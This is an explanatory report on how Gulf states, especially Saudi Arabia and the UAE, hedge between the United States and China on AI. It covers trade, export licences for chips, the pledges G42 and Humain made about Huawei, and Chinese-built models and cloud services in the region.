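# The Gulf states' hedging between the United States and China on AI

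## Why do the Gulf states deal with both the United States and China on AI?

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a bloc of six Arab monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). All six have published national strategies for artificial intelligence. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have gone furthest, with plans for some of the world's largest data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. According to *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), the aim is to turn oil money into an industry that can outlast oil. The Gulf has capital and cheap energy but must import much of the technology, and the two main sellers, the United States and China, are rivals. American firms design the most advanced AI chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. Chinese firms dominate the building of the region's 5G mobile networks,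 and China is the bloc's largest trading partner. Foreign policy scholars call dealing with both rivals "hedging".

### What hedging means

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending wholly on either. The term comes from finance, where an investor spreads a portfolio to limit the damage from one bad bet. According to Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, a hedging state signals that it is not taking sides and spreads its economic and strategic ties widely. It also adopts contradictory measures, deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another, so that it has a fallback if a relationship sours.

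A state that aligns with one power can no longer fall back on the other. It may align to resist a threatening rival, mostly through arms and alliances, which scholars call balancing. Or it may join the stronger side for safety or profit, which they call bandwagoning.

Neutrality is harder to tell apart from hedging. Both involve refusing to choose between rivals, but a hedging state deals extensively with both, while a neutral state may have little to do with either. Neutral states also often declare their position openly, as Austria does in a constitutional law. Kuik notes that hedging states almost never admit to hedging, because doing so would amount to telling a partner that they distrust it. Figiaconi (2025), in *Choosing not to choose*, still classes hedging as a kind of neutrality, reasoning that the hedging state holds a balanced position between the two powers.

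The Gulf states fit that condition poorly. Bahrain hosts the US Fifth Fleet, Kuwait and Qatar host permanent US bases, and these countries are clearly not equidistant between the United States and China. Kuik nonetheless lists Qatar and the UAE among the US allies that hedge. *The art of hedging* (Bakir and Al-Shamari, 2025) applies the term to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE while taking their traditional security alignment with Washington as given. In this looser sense, a Gulf state can lean heavily towards the United States and still be hedging, provided it keeps enough ties with China to have a real choice when Washington makes demands.

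### What each power supplies

The Gulf states rely on the United States for security, and China has shown little wish to take over that role. Leber (2025), in *Imports and Influence*, notes that American arms sales to the region have remained stable through years of disputes over human rights and reliability. When the UAE and Qatar bought arms elsewhere, they bought mostly from France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Gulf states have tended to buy Chinese weapons when the United States refused to sell them its own, as with the long-range ballistic missiles that Saudi Arabia has bought on and off since the 1980s. Leber also cites a study by Mohammed Alsudairi and Andrea Ghiselli, who found that most Chinese foreign policy experts oppose any military commitment in the Middle East. Saudi commentators don't expect one, but they find it useful to let American officials worry about a Saudi "dash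 to Beijing" because the worry can produce concessions.

In trade, however, China comes first. An opinion piece in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, puts trade between China and the GCC at more than $288 billion in 2024. Semafor's *China overtakes the West in trade with the Gulf* (2025) reports a lower count for the same year, $257 billion, from the think tank Asia House. Even that was just ahead of the $256 billion that the Gulf traded with the eurozone, the United Kingdom and the United States combined. The United States ranked fourth among the GCC's trading partners in 2023, according to the Oman Observer, and sold the GCC goods worth $57.7 billion.

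China is the GCC's largest trading partner, but it does not dominate the bloc's trade. The GCC's goods trade totaled $1.6 trillion in 2024, according to official figures reported in Arab News' *GCC countries' merchandise foreign trade volume reaches $1.6tn* (2025), so China's share is around a sixth. Meanwhile, the UAE's trade with the United States reached a record $39 billion in 2025, including $31.4 billion in American exports, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* (2026).

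Oil, gas and related products made up 88.3 percent of GCC exports to China in 2023, according to the Oman Observer's *GCC-China trade reaches $297.9 billion in 2023*. The Gulf states buy nearly everything else from China, and increasingly they buy technology. Leber finds that the bloc's imports from China have almost tripled since 2008, while those from the United States flattened out around 2012. Chinese telecom and data storage suppliers typically charge much less than their competitors. Between 2018 and 2023, while the Gulf was building its 5G networks, almost 80 percent of the mobile base stations it imported (by value) came from China.

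The two relationships have conflicted before. The UAE wanted to buy the American F-35 fighter, but US officials objected to its strategic ties with China. According to Leber, the UAE eventually dropped the purchase rather than satisfy those objections. This precedent shows that even a very attractive American offer can fail to persuade a Gulf state to break with China.

### China's leverage over minerals

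China showed in 2025 that it can also withhold goods other countries need, though accounts of the Gulf's position tend to attribute that power to the United States. Ahmed Aboudouh, writing for ORF Middle East, reports that in April Beijing retaliated against new American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of certain rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and special alloys. In October it extended the requirement to foreign goods containing Chinese components, so a producer in a third country would need Chinese approval to sell its own product.

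The Gulf states buy few of these minerals directly, so the controls reached them through their suppliers. The price of yttrium oxide outside China, which is used in heat-resistant turbine coatings, rose 4,400 percent between January and November 2025. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, was then installing five large gas turbines at a Saudi power plant and had to work with the US government to build up stocks. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so a shortage of turbine coatings can delay an AI programme even without restrictions on chips. Beijing would keep this leverage even if it lifted a particular rule, because Gulf planners now know it is willing to use it.

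The Gulf states responded by working with both sides. The Saudi mining company Maaden agreed to build a rare-earth refinery in the kingdom with the American firm MP Materials and the US Department of Defense, keeping a 51 percent stake. The UAE, and soon afterwards Qatar, joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Saudi Arabia also awarded mining licences to China's Zijin Mining, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, toured the region that December and urged a free trade agreement.

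### How one AI system can have several suppliers

An AI system has five layers: telecom networks, data centres and cloud, chips, models, and applications. Suppose a doctor in Riyadh asks a chatbot about a drug. The chatbot is the application, the only layer the doctor sees. The question travels over a telecom network to a data centre, whose owner may rent out its computing power over the internet as a cloud service. Chips in the data centre run the model, the trained program that composes the answer.

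A customer can buy chips, network services and AI models separately. The network carries a user's question equally well whoever made the chips. A model is a very large file of numbers, and some developers release "open-weight" models that anyone can download, run and modify. A Chinese open-weight model can run on American chips in an Emirati building. A government can therefore choose the American product where it is clearly better and the Chinese one where it is cheaper or comes with fewer conditions.

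The difficulty of replacing established systems and American security concerns both limit this freedom. The National points out that swapping a supplier is easy compared with replacing a communications network or a cloud system after years of investment. An American official deciding whether to let chips into a data centre will also want to know who built the network that connects it and who else can log in.

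### Export licences and diversion

That official most likely works for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences. A licence permits a seller to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a named buyer abroad. The seller applies by stating what it would ship, to whom and for what use. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as how the buyer must guard the equipment and which customers it may serve.

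The licence conditions exist mainly to prevent diversion, which means passing controlled technology, or remote access to it, to a buyer the licence does not allow. A company could resell the servers or, more subtly, keep them in place and rent a Chinese company time on the chips over the internet. Global Finance's *GCC's Balancing Act Amid US-China Tensions* recounts that in 2023 the Biden administration tightened its chip restrictions on a long list of countries through which China might get access, many of them in the Middle East.

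The buyer named on a US export licence matters a good deal. In October 2025, months after President Trump announced an AI partnership with the UAE, Leber wrote that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would let advanced chips go to American companies operating in the UAE but still not directly to the Emirati firm G42.

### G42, Humain and the other four states

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018, builds data centres and sells AI and cloud services to customers including hospitals and government departments. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and its backers include the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after the group had promised to cut its ties with the Chinese telecom and chip maker Huawei.

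Humain is the much younger Saudi counterpart. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 and chairs it, and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, finances it. Soliman describes it as a state-owned holding company with a remit from data centres to ALLaM, an Arabic language model. In both countries, the firm that asks Washington for chips is very close to the ruler. American officials can therefore treat its promises almost as the state's own, but that closeness also gives them reason to worry about whom else the state is talking to.

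Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the most prominent Gulf states in AI, largely because of their scale. Saudi Arabia's economy was worth about $1.27 trillion in 2025 and the UAE's $569 billion, against $105 billion for Oman. They also started early. The UAE created a ministry for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia created a national data and AI authority in 2019. The UAE and the United States plan an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and Saudi Arabia's Humain is also building on the gigawatt scale. In April 2025, Boston Consulting Group put Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the second-highest of its four rating categories and the other four Gulf states one step below.

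Qatar is the most likely to join them. In late 2025 it set up a national AI company, Qai, and entered a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Its foreign ties are an extreme case of the regional pattern. According to *Choosing Not To Choose* (2026), an article on Qatari policy, the country hosts the American air base at Al Udeid and sells gas to China under contracts of record length.

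Kuwait has moved more cautiously and has no such company, though Microsoft plans a cloud region there and Kuwait's sovereign fund has joined an AI investment partnership with Microsoft, BlackRock and the Emirati fund MGX. Bahrain has hosted an Amazon cloud region since 2019. Oman is investing in chip design, assembly and testing rather than giant data centres. None of the three is seeking nearly as many advanced chips as Saudi Arabia or the UAE, so Washington has less to bargain over with them.

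### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American forces, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. The American bases that were supposed to protect these states had made them targets. The strikes began with military sites and then appear to have spread to airports, ports, energy facilities and urban areas, according to *Caught Between, Embedded Within* (Faheema, 2026). Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the ocean, fell sharply. *The Iran War Is Pushing the Gulf Beyond Washington* (Hudson, 2026) cites a 7 percent contraction in Qatar's economy.

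Some analysts concluded that the old arrangement with the United States was finished. *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* (Quilliam and Alexander, 2026) argued in March that Gulf states should stop relying on American guarantees. Most later assessments were less drastic. The Israeli institute INSS (2026) judged in April that the war had exposed the limits of the guarantee, but that the Gulf had no better option and would keep hedging. In May, Chatham House's *China will benefit from the Iran war* (2026) ruled out China as a replacement guarantor but expected it to help shape the new regional order. In September, John Calabrese wrote in AGSI's *The Gulf's Shift to Layered Security* that the United States was still the only outside power that could provide high-end deterrence, and that the Gulf states were adding other partners and defences without a common strategy.

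These are analysts' opinions, and most of them concern missiles and Iran. Faheema's paper, for example, is about hedging among the United States, Iran and Israel, with little about China. Still, writers in Israel, Britain, the United States and the Gulf agree that no other country is available to take over the American role. If they are right, the war gave Gulf governments more reason to want alternatives to Washington without making them need it any less.

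The consequences for AI are less clear. On 26 February, two days before the war, Soliman argued that the United States could benefit from Gulf computing power without having to defend it as it once defended oil, because operators can copy data and move work elsewhere when a site goes down. The article in The National, written after six months of war, focuses more on how the United States and China might use technology to press the Gulf. It expects that pressure will probably come through technical terms, such as conditions on advanced chips or restrictions on certain platforms, rather than an open ultimatum to pick a side. Decisions made under those terms can tie a country to one supplier's technology for a long time.

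## What Chinese AI technology do the Gulf states use?

Chinese firms supply something at almost every layer of the Gulf's AI systems. They made most of the region's recent mobile base stations, they rent out cloud computing from inside Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and one of them built the Arabic model that Humain launched in September 2026. Chips are the exception. Huawei has offered its AI processors in the Gulf but has apparently not sold any. Some of the other projects are smaller or less finished than their announcements suggest.

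### Telecom networks

Telecom equipment is the oldest layer of Chinese technology in the Gulf states. Huawei won much of this business around 2019, while the United States was urging its partners to exclude the company. In Bahrain, the operator VIVA chose Huawei for its 5G network in 2019, while its rival Batelco chose Ericsson of Sweden. Zain launched 5G in Kuwait the same year with Huawei equipment. STC in Saudi Arabia, du in the UAE and Ooredoo in Qatar are also Huawei customers. Leber gives figures on base stations for all six Gulf states.

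Gulf operators tend to buy from several vendors, so Huawei has competition. Nokia, for example, announced its first Saudi research centre in September 2026. G42 promised to drop Huawei (Fortune, 2025), but a national phone operator would find that much harder to do. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) calls the Gulf's recent turn towards American partners fragile because the underlying Chinese infrastructure is still in use.

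### Cloud services

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. A local region lets customers rent computing power without sending their data abroad, which is important to governments and banks. Huawei opened a region in Riyadh in September 2023, after pledging $400 million over five years. Alibaba had entered Saudi Arabia in 2022 through the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, a venture with STC and other Saudi investors that began with about $238 million in capital. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the Wilson Center, an American research institute, lists both regions and an Alibaba region in the UAE.

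Saudi policy helps create demand for cloud services by requiring government offices to use them before buying hardware for new projects. Wildcats and Black Sheep's *How China Is Gaining Ground In the Middle East Cloud Computing Race* (2025), a blog's repost of reporting by Rest of World, attributes Huawei's and Alibaba's gains to their attention to government priorities and worries about where data is kept.

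Tencent's Saudi cloud region took longer to open than its publicity implied. Mubasher's *Tencent Cloud launches Middle East cloud region in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Tencent launched the region at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference, and committed more than $150 million over the next few years. But later in 2025, executives were still "finalizing the launch", according to Arab News' *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* (2025). At that stage, Tencent's Saudi business consisted mainly of serving Chinese companies in the kingdom, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tencent Deepens Digital Footprint in Saudi Arabia to Support Smart Transformation*.

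The customer base has since widened. In August 2026 Trukker, one of the largest digital freight networks in the Middle East, agreed to move its platform onto Tencent's Saudi cloud region and adopt Tencent's AI coding tool, according to Xinhua's *آفاق جديدة للتعاون الصيني-السعودي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Tencent then obtained a Saudi licence to serve government and financial clients, as Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September. By November it was expanding its Riyadh infrastructure, according to Jambi's *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (2026).

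The newest arrival is BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On 1 September 2026 it announced a partnership with the Saudi telecom operator Mobily to launch its first public cloud region in the Middle East and Africa. The region will use Mobily's existing data centres in the kingdom and focus on media, AI and games. Nobody has announced that it is open. The Saudi communications ministry puts the joint investment at more than $150 million (MCIT, *LEAP 2026 Day Two*, 2026), while Ismail (*Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia*, 2026) puts it at $120–150 million.

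Either sum is modest next to the roughly $2.5 billion in announcements the ministry counted that day, of which BytePlus and Mobily accounted for about 6 percent. One Saudi company, Al Moammar Information Systems, pledged $1.2 billion for data centres. At the same conference, Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a Saudi data centre, its first outside the United States.

American cloud providers are stronger than Chinese ones in the smaller Gulf states. Amazon has a cloud region in Bahrain, Microsoft and Google each have one in Qatar, and Microsoft plans another in Kuwait. Chinese cloud investment has gone mostly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which also want the most American chips.

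### Chips

In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about the Ascend 910B, an older AI processor. The quantities were in the low thousands and no deal was final, as The Jerusalem Post relayed. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had just struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, so any Huawei sale would have been tiny by comparison.

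Potential buyers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest in Huawei's AI chips, according to the Bloomberg text in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Saudi Arabia seemed more open. SDAIA, the state data and AI authority, was a possible buyer, but it was unclear whether it would go ahead, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*.

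Huawei's Ascend chips were at least a generation behind Nvidia's, by its own estimate and that of US officials. It also lacked the supply to export the more advanced Ascend 910C. Instead it offered customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that runs on those chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). Gulf customers who accepted would have had their computing done in China, which poorly suits governments that want it done on their own soil.

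No Gulf sale appears to have followed. Huawei was still seeking sales nearby in August 2026, when it bid to export 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. AMD processors in Saudi Arabia, linked by Cisco networking equipment, were already serving Humain's customers by the end of that month, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

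### DeepSeek and K2 Think

An open-weight model is much easier to import than a chip because it can be downloaded. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the digital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that it was running DeepSeek's AI in its data centre in Dammam. Because the data centre is in Saudi Arabia, Aramco can use the model without sending its questions to DeepSeek's servers in China.

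The UAE has also built its own model on a Chinese one. In September 2025, two months after the reports that the UAE had no interest in Huawei's chips, MBZUAI released K2 Think, a model for working through hard mathematical problems. MBZUAI built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) names Qwen in its abstract.

To make K2 Think, the Abu Dhabi team first trained Qwen on long worked solutions. It then solved about 79 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest on a single try. The team next applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, using nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a computer can check. When a user asks a question, one model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best. The public version ran on hardware from Cerebras, an American chip company.

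Cheng and colleagues say they chose Qwen because it was small enough for quick experiments and nobody had yet tuned it for reasoning, so they could see what their own methods added. They also describe the project as a way to learn how to extend their university's in-house models. K2 Think is therefore good evidence that Emirati researchers will use Chinese technology when it suits them, but weak evidence that they depend on it.

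### humain-m3

Humain, by contrast, had a Chinese company build its model. It unveiled humain-m3, a large Arabic-language model, at LEAP on 3 September 2026. The headline of its press release (HUMAIN, 2026) credits MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, as the developer, and the text, which GDN Online carried, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". Some coverage gives the impression that Humain adapted an existing Chinese model instead. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes an analyst who describes MiniMax as providing the foundation for a local developer.

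MiniMax built the Arabic version from MiniMax-M3, the open-weight model it had launched on 1 June. The Arabic version has 428 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it uses only part of the network, about 23 billion parameters, on each piece of text, which makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests. To improve its Arabic, MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text originally written in Arabic.

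Humain reports an average score of 89.37 percent across seven public Arabic benchmarks, with first place on five of them. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) gives the comparison:

| Model | Developer | Average on seven Arabic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | MiniMax, for Humain | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3 (before the Arabic training) | MiniMax | 80.34% |

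These are Humain's figures, and the announcement names no outside tester. A two-point lead on a seller's own tests is weak evidence. The nine-point gain over the original MiniMax-M3 is more informative because it compares a model with its own starting point, though a trillion tokens of training text can include public test questions. Independent testing is possible. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) describes a leaderboard set up at Stanford with the company Arabic.AI, which also uses seven benchmarks, including questions from school exams.

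The model is available only as a preview for researchers and developers on Humain's online platform. Humain planned to publish the weights in October 2026, after further safety training, and does not appear to have done so yet.

### What Humain controls and what it doesn't

A customer who uses a model over the internet can suddenly lose access. Wallstreetcn cites a case from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to its new Fable 5 model because of a US export-control order. Service resumed in July, after less than three weeks, but the suspension would have worried a government planning to run public services on a foreign model.

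Downloaded weights remove that risk. A company that holds them can run the model on its own machines, keep users' data in the country, train the model further and decide when to change versions. The Chinese developer cannot turn it off. The analyst in *Global Times* calls the result "controllable, upgradable". "Controllable" is fair, but "upgradable" needs some qualification.

Humain can adjust the model it has, but it relies on outside developers for a better starting model. MiniMax released the weights of a newer model, M3.1 Flash, on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). In December MiniMax introduced M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as humain-m3. Three months after its launch, Humain's model was therefore already based on an older generation. To catch up, Humain would have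 to commission MiniMax again, learn to do the Arabic training itself, or switch to another developer's model. If MiniMax stopped publishing weights, Humain would keep its current model, but that model would quickly lose value as newer ones came out.

The licence also ties Humain to MiniMax. Humain intends to publish humain-m3 under the MiniMax Community License, so the Chinese contractor's terms will apply to a model that a Saudi state company ordered. According to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*, an automated news summary, the original M3's licence allows free commercial use only to individuals and companies with less than $20 million in annual revenue. Larger firms would presumably need a separate agreement.

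Humain can test how the model behaves, but inspecting its billions of parameters won't reveal everything MiniMax used to train the original.

Humain can replace MiniMax more easily than a phone operator can replace its base stations, because it can run a different model on the same chips. Saudi Arabia also has its own ALLaM models. But Humain would have fewer strong candidates if it used only American open-weight models. According to a Hugging Face report that Liu cites, in almost every month of 2026 the largest and best-performing open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than anything an American lab had released.

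### Driverless taxis and investment

Driverless taxis are the most visible Chinese AI in the Gulf. In April 2026 the Chinese internet company Baidu and Dubai Taxi launched a commercial service that lets passengers hail driverless cars through Baidu's Apollo Go, according to Xinhua's *التعاون الصيني الخليجي في الذكاء الاصطناعي يسجل تقدما ملموسا* (2026). Baidu's 2025 agreement with Dubai's transport authority set a target of 1,000 cars by 2028. Warner's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia is also expecting Chinese robotaxis.

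Other projects are further from daily use. Lenovo planned to begin mass production of a laptop in Riyadh by the end of 2026. In July the Chinese robot maker Robot Phoenix signed an agreement to supply machines to Saudi Arabia's Swarm Robotics, which is to find customers and install and maintain the equipment.

Gulf money also goes into Chinese AI companies. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, was a cornerstone investor when MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A cornerstone investor agrees before a share offering to buy a set amount and usually promises to hold it for six months. Xinhua does not give the size of the stake. MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165, and their price had more than doubled to HK$361.40 at the close on the day after Humain's announcement, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM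 Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026).

A stake like this doesn't give Abu Dhabi control of MiniMax or a claim on its technology, and the fund may have invested only for the return. The fund also backed the Hong Kong listing of Edge Medical, a Chinese maker of surgical robots.

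## What did Washington demand, and what did G42 and Humain promise?

Before approving large chip sales to G42 and Humain, the US government wanted both companies to keep out Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. G42 agreed in 2023 to pull back from China, and Humain said in 2025 that it would never buy Huawei equipment. Neither company's full commitments are public, so their exact scope is partly guesswork. That scope became important when Humain commissioned a model from a Chinese company.

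### G42's break with China

G42 used to have extensive Chinese ties. It worked with Huawei, held shares in ByteDance and had links to the biotech company BGI Genomics. The New York Times reported on these ties in November 2023. In December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company had to choose between the United States and China. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

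American officials influenced that choice. In 2023, G42 and BIS reached an understanding that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), which cites people familiar with the discussions.

By April 2024 G42 was selling its Chinese holdings, including its ByteDance shares, in exchange for assured access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 the same month, after what it called close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In June Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal because it gave G42 an alternative to Huawei.

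G42 says it began replacing Chinese parts in 2022, before the newspaper report and the understanding with BIS. It also told Bloomberg that it wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which it said were American. This may well explain the change of hardware, since a company building AI data centres had good reason to prefer Nvidia. But it doesn't explain why G42 sold its ByteDance shares, because owning part of TikTok's parent company doesn't slow down a data centre. Peng's remark about having to choose is also hard to reconcile with a purely commercial decision. G42 may have started early for its own reasons, but American pressure better explains how far it went.

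### The diffusion rule and the 2025 chip deals

These concessions did not settle how many chips the UAE could buy. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025, sorting countries into three tiers. Companies from top-tier countries, which were mostly close American allies, could buy advanced chips without limit. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the second tier and would have had only limited access, according to Bean in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. Israel, Switzerland and Portugal were also in that tier, so being in it did not necessarily reflect a country's ties to China.

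The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". BIS stopped enforcing the rule at once but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

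The UAE unveiled the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus during President Trump's tour of the Gulf that week. According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026), at the centre of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American companies and that will use Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Humain planned to buy from Nvidia and AMD. The sellers still needed export licences before they could ship to G42 or Humain.

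### The warning about Huawei's chips

On the day it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. It then removed that phrase from its press release, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The revised release refers instead to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

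The new wording is softer, but the guidance behind it still applies. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that the Chinese chips were likely developed or produced in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has broken those controls in connection with it. A company anywhere in the world that uses an Ascend chip therefore risks US enforcement action. For a Gulf firm with a large Nvidia order awaiting approval, that risk was probably reason enough to avoid Ascend chips.

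On 21 May, China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In theory, a Gulf company therefore faced legal risk from Washington if it used Ascend chips and from Beijing if it refused them on Washington's instructions. It could avoid both by rejecting the chips for commercial reasons, which was easy while Nvidia's were better.

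### Humain's pledge and the November 2025 approvals

In October 2025 Humain was still waiting for Washington to clear its chips. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he was confident of approval because Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

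Humain probably gave up little by making its promise. It was five months old and presumably had little Chinese business to unwind, whereas G42 had to unwind years of it.

The Commerce Department approved the exports on 19 November, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Until then, the commerce secretary had refused to let G42 buy advanced chips directly.

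Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not spell out. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still discussing them with the companies on the day of the announcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the licences for Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the two countries also required those countries to match each dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States.

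Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered less than 6 percent of that number, so Washington kept considerable leverage.

### The UAE's licence exemption

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. It kept its licence requirement for advanced chips going to the country but exempted a list of approved recipients, as set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

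| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive advanced chips without a licence? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
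| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | They can apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. BIS's other restrictions on users and uses still apply. For example, chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence even if they stay in Abu Dhabi.

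G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption after April 2027 if they become US companies or if BIS approves them again. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company would involve, an odd omission given that the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. The deadline preserves leverage that Washington would otherwise lose by waiving licences, because it can review the group's conduct before deciding whether to renew the exemption.

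The exemption rested on more than G42's divestment from China, though that may have been necessary. The rule never mentions Huawei. BIS justifies it by citing the UAE's help during the 2026 war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's own export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

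Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule. Like Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, it remains in a group of countries to which BIS restricts exports because of concerns about missile technology, and advanced chips for that group still need a licence. Humain therefore has permission for a limited quantity, while G42 has a temporary exemption with no stated cap. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy around 27,000 chips, starting before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The initial 27,000 would fit under the 2025 ceiling of 35,000, but the later deployments may well need new approvals.

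### What the promises leave out

Both promises bind companies rather than countries. G42 sold its Chinese shares, but the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was free to buy into MiniMax two years later. Humain has promised to avoid Huawei, but Saudi Arabia's largest phone operator still runs on Huawei equipment, and Huawei still rents out cloud computing from Riyadh.

G42's pledge was also broader than Humain's. Peng spoke of choosing between two countries, and G42 gave up investments as well as suppliers. Amin named only one supplier and one kind of purchase. Taken literally, his pledge would let Humain buy servers from another Chinese manufacturer, though the company's private guarantees may rule that out.

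Only BIS is in a good position to check compliance. It monitors whether the companies meet the conditions of the November 2025 approvals, and it has an export control officer in the UAE. Outsiders can't check because nobody has published the requirements. If G42 still had Huawei equipment in its network, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak.

Amin's public pledge doesn't cover MiniMax's open-weight model, which is downloadable software from a company other than Huawei, not equipment. Humain probably made no private promise to avoid Chinese models either, because it named MiniMax in the headline of its announcement and would have had little reason to publicize a breach to the US government, which licenses its chips.

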